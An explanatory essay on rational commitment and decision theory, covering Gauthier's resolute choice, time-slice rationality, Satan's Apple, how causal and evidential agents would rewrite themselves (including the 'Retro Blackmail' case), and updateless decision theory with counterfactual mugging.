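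The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests that reflective agents might create such reasons through what the psychiatrist George Ainslie called "private side bets". When a choice will recur, the agent might be staking its trust in its own resolutions. If it breaks tonight's resolution to clean the kitchen, it has less reason to expect that it will keep tomorrow's, and its later selves may stop following the resolutions it makes. An agent that resolves to drink a single glass of toxin has much less at stake, unless it expects to need its own trust again.

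### The case for resolve

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they helped each other. But the farmer with the earlier crop is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so he will gain nothing by returning her help. She knows this and is too good a judge of sincerity for him to deceive her, so they harvest alone.

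Many theorists would say that the farmer is rational but unlucky to be in a situation where rationality puts him at a disadvantage. Gauthier replies that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. On Gauthier's view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the benefits of actions it allows, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would be better at the time.

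When the time comes to act on a commitment, Gauthier's agent compares how its life will go if it honours the commitment with how its life would have gone if it had never made it. If honouring the commitment does at least as well, the agent honours it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and the agent does whatever is now best.

If you would accept a day of illness for $10,000, drinking the toxin leaves you $990,000 better off than if you had never formed the intention to drink it, so you should drink it. If you promised to meet someone and forgot that you needed the time to prepare for an important interview, you should break the promise. If you offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, you should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to you, because nobody would deal with a buyer who backed out whenever he realised he had offered too much.

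An agent applying the same test would not carry out a threat that has failed, since doing so leaves it worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier's agent therefore can't sincerely make such threats. Gauthier had previously argued that deterrence was rational, and he admitted that this result would be "somewhat embarrassing".

Gauthier also asks us to imagine that you could be strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube that would release the toxin into your mouth at eight in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, it would be worth the discomfort. Simply deciding to drink the toxin would spare you the night on the couch, so Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

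Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, also tried to show that the later self has a reason to cooperate. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he held that a plan should be defensible both when the agent makes it and when it carries it out. A sophisticated agent wastes resources protecting itself from its later selves, who would have wanted those resources too.

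In the cheese example, if the Monday self expects the Tuesday self to wait, it leaves the cheese alone, which is worth 8 to it instead of 6. The Tuesday self then also gets 8, by its own weights, instead of finding the cheese already gone. Without that expectation, the Monday self might give up as much as 2 units for a box that wouldn't open until Wednesday. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes the same attraction in an everyday case. Someone who means to watch one episode of a television show in her coffee break, but then wants another, seems to do better by her own standards if she resists without giving anything up to bind herself in advance.

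### Why would a later self comply?

On Tuesday, however, the cheese is still there. The Tuesday self can eat it, which is worth 10, or wait for something worth 8, and eating the cheese will not retroactively take it away. McClennen's argument shows that the Tuesday self benefits from having been expected to wait, which is different from benefiting by waiting.

The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory asks what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of a plan. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, its utilities should reflect that. Waiting might then be worth more than 10 to the Tuesday self, in which case a sophisticated chooser would wait too. If the agent doesn't care about commitments but is unable to reconsider, it has no choice to make on Tuesday, because it bound itself on Monday.

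Gauthier can reply that this assumes a rational act has to be the best one available at the time, which he denies. But his argument from the couch shows only that you should arrange to drink the toxin if you can. Parfit would agree with that, just as he approves of taking Schelling's drug, so the argument doesn't establish Gauthier's alternative.

Parfit gives his own example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). You and I are on a desert island, and each of us can tell what the other is disposed to do. You always carry out your threats, and you plan to make me your slave by threatening to set off a bomb. My only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. I succeed, but you have a momentary lapse and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, I should keep the coconut, even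 though you will then kill us both.

Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. By the test in *Assure and Threaten*, I should hand over the coconut, since ignoring the threat would leave me worse off than if I had never become a threat-ignorer (assuming slavery is better than death). But the test has trouble with other kinds of bad luck. Suppose you win the billionaire's million, but thieves hear of it and take everything you own. You are now worse off than if you had never formed the intention, so the test excuses you from drinking the toxin, even though the billionaire paid you. A referee raised a problem of this kind, and Gauthier thought he could solve it by assessing whole policies instead of single commitments.

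For someone designing an agent, what the agent will do matters more than whether its acts count as rational. An agent that deliberates as Gauthier recommends could win the million dollars in Kavka's toxin puzzle without rewriting its goals or physically restraining itself, whereas an agent that reconsiders every choice on its merits could not.

### Moments and lives

Gauthier's test evaluates an agent's life as a whole, but Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that rationality applies only to an agent at a particular time, or "time-slice". The first part of his view, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

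One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe from her present evidence, without settling that question. He concludes that the requirements of rationality shouldn't refer to personal identity. He also argues that being rational means being sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

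A natural objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without new evidence. Physicists at a conference hold equally varied views, yet nobody calls the conference irrational. Hedden says the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, whereas Frank's selves have the same evidence and so should have the same beliefs, just as physicists with the same evidence should agree.

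These arguments are about belief, but Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* applies the time-slice view to rationality in general. On this view, last night's resolution to drink the toxin matters this afternoon only through its present effects, such as a memory, a habit or some pride in keeping your word. If none of these gives you a reason to drink, you have none. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) discusses people who can foresee that their desires will lead them to ruin themselves. On the time-slice view, such a person may never have made an irrational choice.

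Some critics think this leaves out the part of rationality that takes time. Podgorski (2016) instead holds that the norms of rationality govern processes, such as changes of belief. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that applies over time, which requires agents to fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who decides in January to visit Paris in the spring must eventually choose dates and book a train, and it would be odd if the January decision had no bearing on whether doing so was rational.

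On Hedden's view, the 30 selves who might clean the kitchen are in the same position as 30 strangers who think alike. The view leaves open whether they should cooperate, which depends on whether each self should consider only what its choice causes or also what that choice indicates about the others.

### Infinitely many sensible choices

The selves in the kitchen fail to cooperate partly because each favours its own day. But *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) shows that selves that want exactly the same thing can also fail to cooperate.

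One of their puzzles involves a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and he accepts because Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he never leaves Hell. Like the naive chooser, he makes the mistake of considering each offer without asking which later ones he will accept.

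In their main example, Satan's Apple, looking ahead doesn't help. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she should take piece 1 whatever else she does. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, she can add this one without being expelled. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

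If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails, because she is choosing between whole selections and taking nothing is better than taking everything. With finitely many options, it is safe to reason one part at a time. For example, if one pair of trousers improves every outfit you could wear, your best outfit must include it. But Eve has no best selection, because adding one more piece would improve any finite selection, so she can only pick a large number and stop.

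Suppose instead that Eve decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. Let the whole apple be worth 1 and expulsion −10. Taking only the first million pieces avoids expulsion and is worth at most 1, while taking every piece is worth −9. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is certain that none of her choices will influence any later one, she is rationally required to take every piece. Even if she plans to stop at a million, she will have the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take the others.

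To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. If he thinks the others are like him, his refusing would be evidence that they will refuse too, and an evidential decision theorist would count this in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists. Gauthier's agent would also avoid expulsion, because it would stop at a million. Keeping to the plan leaves it better off than having had no plan.

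If Eve can bind herself, she can avoid the problem by committing to the first million pieces. She then has no further decisions to make, so she is back in the position of someone who chooses everything at once. Unlike Ulysses, who needed the rope because the song was going to distort his values, Eve needs to bind herself even though her values never change.

The binding has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with noticing that even a tiny independent chance of a lapse at each piece would ruin the plan. If that chance were one in ten million, Eve would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. A habit that makes cooperation only somewhat more likely can be enough for an agent with 30 later selves, but not for Eve.

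Sometimes an agent can cooperate with its future selves just by forming an intention. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer matters, so he is always indifferent, and he happens to say "0" every time. He did nothing wrong if he was unable to form an intention at the start to say "1", but he was irrational not to form one if he could have and it would have made him more likely to win.

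*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* generalises the apple case and shows that agents like Eve are open to a money pump, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". On their view, a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

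The same excuse could apply to Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist could have got the million by binding itself to take one box before the prediction, so by the same principle, missing the million would not count against CDT. Someone who accepts this can still agree with Arntzenius and colleagues that rational agents should welcome the power to bind themselves.

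## What causal and evidential decision theorists would turn themselves into

Eve's values never change, yet she does better if she can bind her later choices. The same can be true of an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), even without an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, if it meets someone who copies it or predicts what it will do.

### Playing against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal decision theorist that will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player cares only about its own payoff. Events happen in this order:

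1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to modify itself.
4. The copies play the game.

If the agent leaves itself alone at step 1, two causal decision theorists will play, both will defect, and each will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, its copy will have the same change, so both will cooperate and each will get 2. Because the other player does not exist yet, the rewrite can causally affect what that player does, so CDT recommends it.

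If the agent misses this chance, each copy can still rewrite itself at step 3 to cooperate. Let p be the probability that the other copy will cooperate. A copy that rewrites itself expects 2p, and one that stays as it is and defects expects 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Neither copy can causally affect the other, so p is the same in both calculations, and rewriting itself lowers a copy's expected payoff by 1 whatever p is. Both copies therefore stay as they are, defect and get 1.

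Many decision theorists accept that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy. Others object that two copies of a deterministic program, given the same inputs, must do the same thing, so the payoff of 3 was never available. Either way, the agent reaches different conclusions about what to do at steps 1 and 3, although its goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing surprising about the game.

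Soares and Fallenstein trace the change to how CDT works out what would happen under each action. It holds fixed everything the action can't affect. The agent's action can affect the other player's move at step 1 but not at step 3, so CDT holds that move fixed only at step 3. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, combined with its method of working out what would happen, its "optimization target". In this example, the preferences stay the same, but the time from which the agent measures its influence moves forward.

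With hyperbolic discounting, an agent's utility function depends on which moment is the present. A causal decision theorist's method of calculating consequences also depends on which moment is the present, even if the agent discounts geometrically.

The agent can still gain from rewriting itself when the copying is imperfect. Suppose the copy does the opposite of the original one time in ten. At step 1, the original then expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it rewrites itself to cooperate and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it stays a defector, so it would give up as much as 0.6 for the rewrite.

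### The rule that CDT would install

An instruction to cooperate is enough for one game, but an agent that could install any rule would want one that covered everything it might meet. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT recommends a successor that will forever do what would have been best by a causal calculation made at the time of the change. We can write this as installing the policy π with the highest value of

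Σ P₀(S if the agent installs π) × U(π and S)

where P₀ gives the agent's probabilities on the day it modifies itself and S runs over the possible states of the world. The successor then does whatever π prescribes for the situation it is in. This is the son of CDT. It stops the drift in the same way that a hyperbolic discounter freezes its weights, by replacing "now" with a date.

Suppose a causal decision theorist modifies itself on Monday, and on Tuesday a predictor scans it to decide how to fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Monday's change affects what the scan will find, so the best policy is to take one box. Suppose also that a second predictor scanned the agent on Sunday. Monday's change can't affect that scan, so the same successor takes both of this predictor's boxes, even if they look just like the first pair. If both predictors are right 99 per cent of the time, the successor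 collects an average of $990,000 from the first and $11,000 from the second.

Whenever the second predictor fills the boxes, even on Friday, the successor will take both if it knows that the prediction depends on Sunday's scan. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem for human choosers at the same point. Until the predictor has the information it bases its prediction on, you can still influence what goes into the opaque box, so you should commit yourself to taking only that one. After that, you should take both.

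The son of CDT has no wish to change again, because it judges any further change by Monday's calculation, according to which it is already the best successor available. But CDT gives no reason to prefer Monday. If the agent had first been able to modify itself on Thursday, it would have installed a rule with Thursday's date in it. Tuesday's scan would then have come before the change, so the successor would have taken both boxes from the first predictor as well as from the second.

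### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that does badly against old predictions can't assume it will rarely face them, because anyone with a copy of its original code can create such a problem at any time. They illustrate this with a case they call Retro Blackmail.

A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher is honest, and anyone with the code can predict the system perfectly. The researcher could release a virus that would cost the system and the researcher $150 million each, unless the system paid the researcher $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if the system looks certain to pay. Before the researcher decides, the system has one chance to repair itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and allows for it in the prediction.

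A system that would accept the repair loses nothing. The researcher can tell from the original code that the system will make itself refuse to pay, so he or she has no reason to release the virus. A system that would decline the repair can expect the researcher to release the virus, and it will pay $100 million.

CDT recommends declining. The researcher's prediction comes from examining the old code, and the system can't causally affect what that examination finds. By its own reckoning, it faces these possibilities:

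| | The researcher finds that the old code accepts the repair | The researcher finds that the old code declines it |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts the repair | No virus, no loss | Virus, no payment, loss of $150 million |
| The system declines the repair | No virus, no loss | Virus, payment, loss of $100 million |

Declining is never worse, and it saves $50 million if the researcher releases the virus, so the system declines. But the old code is the system's own, so the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which puts the system in the bottom right-hand cell.

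If q is the system's probability that the old code declines, the repair lowers its expected wealth by q × $50 million. The system can consistently be certain that the old code declines, and it would then pay any sum below $50 million to avoid the repair. Soares and Fallenstein give the figure $49 million. After paying that, the system would still have to pay the blackmailer, losing $149 million in total. It could have avoided any loss by accepting the free repair.

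An earlier chance to make the repair would not help, because even on its first day the system would regard anything someone later ran from its original code as a separate agent that its choices could not influence. Any successor it built would inherit this view and pay too. But if the researcher were going to steal the code only after the repair, the repair would affect what the researcher read, and CDT would recommend paying up to $100 million for it.

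### Evidential decision theory is unstable too

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has no need to modify itself before playing against a copy. It cooperates anyway, because its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes a contract that costs $300,000 and makes agents pay $2,000 if they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent declines the contract, since it will take one box without it. A causal agent signs, but only if the predictor has not yet made the prediction.

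EDT has trouble when an agent learns something before it acts. Meacham discusses Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent can see whether the million is there, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out. Before looking, the agent would rather be the kind of agent that takes only one box whatever it sees.

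Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose whether to look into the opaque box, and find that an evidential agent avoids looking. Although the information is free and accurate, the agent foresees that its later self would take both boxes after seeing it. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, it expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and $11,000 if it does, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, because it will take both boxes either way.

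EDT agents are also vulnerable to their own kind of blackmail. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an AI system has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the system a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't pay. The message explains this procedure.

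When the message arrives, EDT recommends paying, because if the system pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent scandals, and a system that pays will receive the message whenever there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A system that refuses receives the message only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Before the researcher starts, EDT would therefore recommend paying up to $99.6 million to become a system that refuses.

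The tickle defence doesn't help here, however well the system knows its own inclinations. The researcher's rule for sending messages links paying to good news, without any hidden cause of the system's choice. A causal agent refuses to pay, since its payment can't affect whether there is a scandal.

In a betting case by Frank Arntzenius, which Meacham also discusses, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if the agent is going to win and loses less if it is going to lose. It can expect to finish $7 down. A causal agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up. Before the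 series, EDT would therefore recommend paying up to $14 to become an agent that bets like the causal one.

This case is less clear than the blackmail case. If an agent is told that it will lose its bet, and notices that it is about to bet on the Red Sox, it can infer that the Yankees will win. It then has a reason to switch, but if it switches it will win, which contradicts what it was told.

### Evidence from actions and evidence from policies

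An evidential agent that plans several steps ahead has to decide how much of its own future to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural versions of EDT, which calculate the probability of the next percept e differently:

Action version: P(e | history, next action)

Policy version: P(e | history, next action, policy for all later steps)

CDT provably has only one version. A CDT agent evaluates an action by imagining it set from outside, which cuts the links between the action and its causes. Later actions set this way give the agent no evidence about earlier events, so including them in the evaluation doesn't change the result.

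Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so EDT recommends against it, while CDT recommends petting the kitten. In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't, it may meet a kitten later. An agent using the policy version of EDT notes at the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent using the action version would draw that conclusion only with a kitten in front of it, so it pays for the test.

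Conditioning on a whole policy does not make EDT stable, because the policy covers only future steps and the agent has already updated on what it has seen. Agents using either version of EDT take both boxes once they have looked inside.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* calls the successor such an agent would install the "son of EDT". Its behavior also depends on when the agent modifies itself. Suppose the agent does so on Monday, when its choice is evidence about what certain other agents will choose. It installs a successor that tries to benefit those agents. If the successor's own choices later turn out to be correlated with a stranger's, it won't cooperate for that reason, because it cares about the correlations its parent had on Monday. It will, however, look for further evidence about those correlations, and may change whom it benefits as a result.

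### Should a decision rule recommend itself?

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision problem, so we can apply a decision rule to that problem and see whether the rule selects itself. Skyrms called the series a "world", and called a rule that selects itself "self-recommending" for that world. CDT is self-recommending for the courier's world of parcels and rain, but not for a world where somebody is about to copy the agent.

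Some failures are not due to a flaw in the rule, so Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget something they now know, expect their utilities to change, or doubt that they will follow the rule. For example, a woman with a drinking problem might enjoy an evening at a bar if she stayed sober, but know that she would probably drink. EDT would recommend staying at home, although it would rank going to the bar and not drinking higher. Even with these agents excluded, EDT fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT fails in Satan's Apple. Meacham takes this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to look for another rule.

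Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would blame these failures on the agent's inability to bind itself. Meacham objects that an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, and compares this with the case of a man who has an appointment with Death. A reliable prediction has settled whether Death will wait for him in Damascus or in Aleppo. Whichever city he decides on, CDT then recommends the other, because he now expects Death to be in the one he chose. If he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. That is a good reason to want a coin, but it doesn't help us judge CDT's advice to a man without one. For Meacham, the lack of a power excuses a rule only if no other rule could do better without that power, and he argues that some could.

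Passing Skyrms's test does not show that a rule serves an agent well, either. The test can reveal that an agent's earlier and later selves disagree, but they may agree on a rule that serves the agent badly. Meacham imagines a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist can never affect what is in them, so it never wants a different rule, and it collects $1,000. Retro Blackmail has the same structure.

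In a similar case for EDT, the agent knows from the start what is in the boxes. If the million is missing, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Meacham does not count this against EDT, because the agent never expected to be richer by taking one box. By contrast, a causal decision theorist whose boxes were filled before its birth expects one-boxers to end up richer than it will.

### Whether to trust the successor

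A designer who accepts CDT may not find any of this worrying. If they trust CDT to make decisions, they should presumably trust its decision about what to become, so they need no separate defence of the son of CDT. A designer who doesn't trust CDT has a problem with the agent even before it modifies itself.

Soares and Fallenstein address designers who hope that an intelligent system will correct any flaws in its own decision rule. They argue that the system will get better at pursuing its present optimization target but will not replace that target with a better one. If CDT is wrong about Retro Blackmail, the designer has to correct it before switching the system on, and if CDT is right, there is nothing to correct. But even a designer who trusts CDT may find the son of CDT harder to predict than CDT itself, because the designer must first work out which decision rule the agent will install.

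Critics also worry about bargaining. Suppose two agents have to divide $10. One makes an offer, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder that has studied the proposer's original code might decide to reject anything below $9.99 from that proposer or from any successor it builds. A proposer that follows causal decision theory treats this policy as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent. It sees nothing to gain by building a tougher successor, because it expects the responder to reject that successor's lower offers too.

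A defender of CDT can reply that the responder has to know where the proposer came from, and that a successor could hide its origins. The responder also needs a way to decide who counts as a successor. If it counts every agent that a causal decision theorist had some part in creating, it may have to turn down good offers from almost everyone. An agent powerful enough to prevent rivals from arising would also never meet such a responder.

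These replies make exploitation look less likely, but they don't show that the son of CDT would handle it well. Accurate prediction is also more plausible for software than for people. Everitt and colleagues note that people already predict one another better than chance, as when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy, and that someone with an AI system's source code could do much better.

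### Rewarded irrationality

The older defence of CDT is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it can be rational to become a one-boxer but not to take one box. The advice in *The Newcomb Problem* is easier to accept, because committing to one box and choosing both happen at different stages. Someone who has made the commitment still has to decide whether to honour it when they reach the boxes.

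Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, writes that he was an "ardent two-boxer" for decades, but that complaints that irrationality is being rewarded now sound "self-pitying" to him. He argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up CDT.

The usual causal analysis includes only the act of taking the boxes. Spohn adds the decision behind the act, meaning the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces it. In the toxin puzzle, the scanner detects this state before midnight, and the same state makes you drink the next day. A firm decision therefore causes both the payment and the drinking. Since you value the money more than a day's health, you should decide to drink.

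He compares this with two stories about smoking. In one, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. CDT recommends smoking if you want to, because abstaining won't remove the gene. In the other, the desire to smoke causes cancer, whether or not you act on it. A rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

For the argument to work in Newcomb's problem, the agent must have made its decision early enough to influence the predictor. But most people would start deliberating only when they saw the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, you may have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

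It is weak advice for someone already standing in front of the boxes, because a person who has always been a two-boxer will just discover that they are one. It is more useful to a designer, who can put the commitment into the original code. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher who stole such code would find that the system was never going to pay, and the system would need no repair.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that an agent who expects Newcomb's problem should bind itself to one box before the prediction, if it can. In his view, it will then take one box without deciding to, because binding turns its later self into an automaton. But he sees no general advantage in becoming a one-boxer before knowing which problems one will face. In his Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in the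 original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge. Doing so gives $1,000 to agents who would take one box in the original and $1,001,000 to those who would take both.

A commenter replied that people constantly reward one another for being trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz suspected that these everyday cases look like Newcomb's problem only if we measure utility in something simple like money, because people also care about their integrity, their reputation and one another.

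When the predictors never make mistakes, an agent that will meet one of the two problems should want to be a one-boxer if its chance of meeting the original problem is at least slightly above 50 per cent. CDT would make the same calculation when choosing a successor. If CDT thought at the time of the change that its successor was more likely to meet the demon, this "son of CDT" might therefore take both boxes even from a predictor who scanned it after the change.

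## Acting as one would have committed to act

The successor that a causal or evidential decision theorist would install depends on when it makes the change. An agent would not need this change if it already did whatever it would have bound itself to do. Wei Dai proposed a rule of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to doing if it had considered its present situation in advance. It does this even if it never made a commitment or thought about the situation before.

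Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas behind UDT, policy selection and logical counterfactuals. Under policy selection, the agent chooses its response as part of a policy and judges that policy by the beliefs it had before it observed anything. Logical counterfactuals concern what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different answer. Dai asks us to imagine being a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as a string and must return an output. Any other program that runs the same algorithm on the same string will return the same output, so the agent's choice determines what all of them return. The choice also affects programs that are only logically related to the agent, such as one that always returns the first bit of the agent's answer.

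Some problems need only one of these ideas. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent observes nothing that could change its mind, so it only needs to recognise that the copy's move will match its own. In the toxin puzzle, the agent only needs to settle on a policy before midnight, because the scanner will detect that policy. In Retro Blackmail, a UDT system would refuse to pay from the start, so it would not need to modify itself.

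### Counterfactual mugging

One problem that needs both ideas comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega, an honest being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided you would have paid on heads. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you the coin has landed heads and asks for the $10.

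Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But once you know that the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing, whereas UDT recommends paying. CDT and EDT would both have recommended committing to pay if you had known about the game earlier.

An agent that used only one of the two ideas would refuse to pay. If it saw that Omega's prediction depended on its answer but had already updated on heads, it would ignore the $100, because the coin did not land tails. If it ignored the result of the toss but treated Omega's prediction as fixed, it would calculate that paying has an expected cost of ½ × $10 = $5 and no benefit.

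Despite the name, an updateless agent can use evidence, because its policy can prescribe different responses to different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red, with a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is ½ at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers.

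### A coin of unknown bias

Demski and colleagues also consider a biased coin. You think every possible bias is equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Whether you should use this evidence depends on how Omega decides who gets the prize.

Suppose first that when the coin lands tails, Omega asks what you would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. If those tosses lead you to assign heads probability q, a policy of paying after them is worth −10q + 100(1 − q), which is positive when q is below 10/11. With ten practice tosses, you would refuse only if all ten were heads. The probability of another head would then be 11/12, and paying would be worth about −$0.83. After nine heads and one tail, the probability of another head is 10/12, and paying is worth about $8.33.

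Now suppose that Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, and gives you the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that you would pay. You should then pay no matter how the practice tosses landed. For example, before the practice tosses, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11. Paying in that case costs you 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 on average, or about $0.83. But it also raises your chance of the prize by 1/11 if the final toss lands tails. That happens half the time, so you gain ½ × 1/11 × $100 on average, or about $4.55.

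UDT thus makes use of the practice tosses if Omega takes them into account, and otherwise treats the coin as fair.

### One response at a time, or all of them together

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses a response only to the observation it has received:

UDT 1.0: π\*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here o is the observation, π\* is the agent's own policy, u is its utility, and E is the average by its original beliefs. In 2010 Dai replaced this with a version that chooses the whole policy at once:

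UDT 1.1: π\* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π\* = π)

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

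A UDT 1.0 agent treats "first time" and "second time" as different observations and chooses a response to each separately. Let g be the probability it assigns to pressing green on the other occasion, and suppose its present choice gives it no evidence about this. Green is then worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so it presses red if g is below one third. It reasons the same way on the other occasion, so it presses red both times, its low estimate of g proves correct, and it gets $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies and presses green twice. If the experimenter had not said which time it was, UDT 1.0 would also have pressed green twice, because a single response would have determined both presses.

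A UDT 1.0 agent that expected to press red twice would gain $5 by turning itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, so UDT 1.0 does not always remove the need for self-modification. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 does remove it in fair problems, but UDT 1.1 is far harder to compute. With 100 possible observations and two responses to each, it chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, while UDT 1.0 compares only two actions at a time.

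### Paying for something that didn't happen

To make counterfactual mugging as uncomfortable as he could, Nesov stipulated that paying changes nothing else in reality, that you will never see Omega again, and that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, if any exist. You therefore can't justify paying by appealing to your reputation or to another version of you who is collecting the prize.

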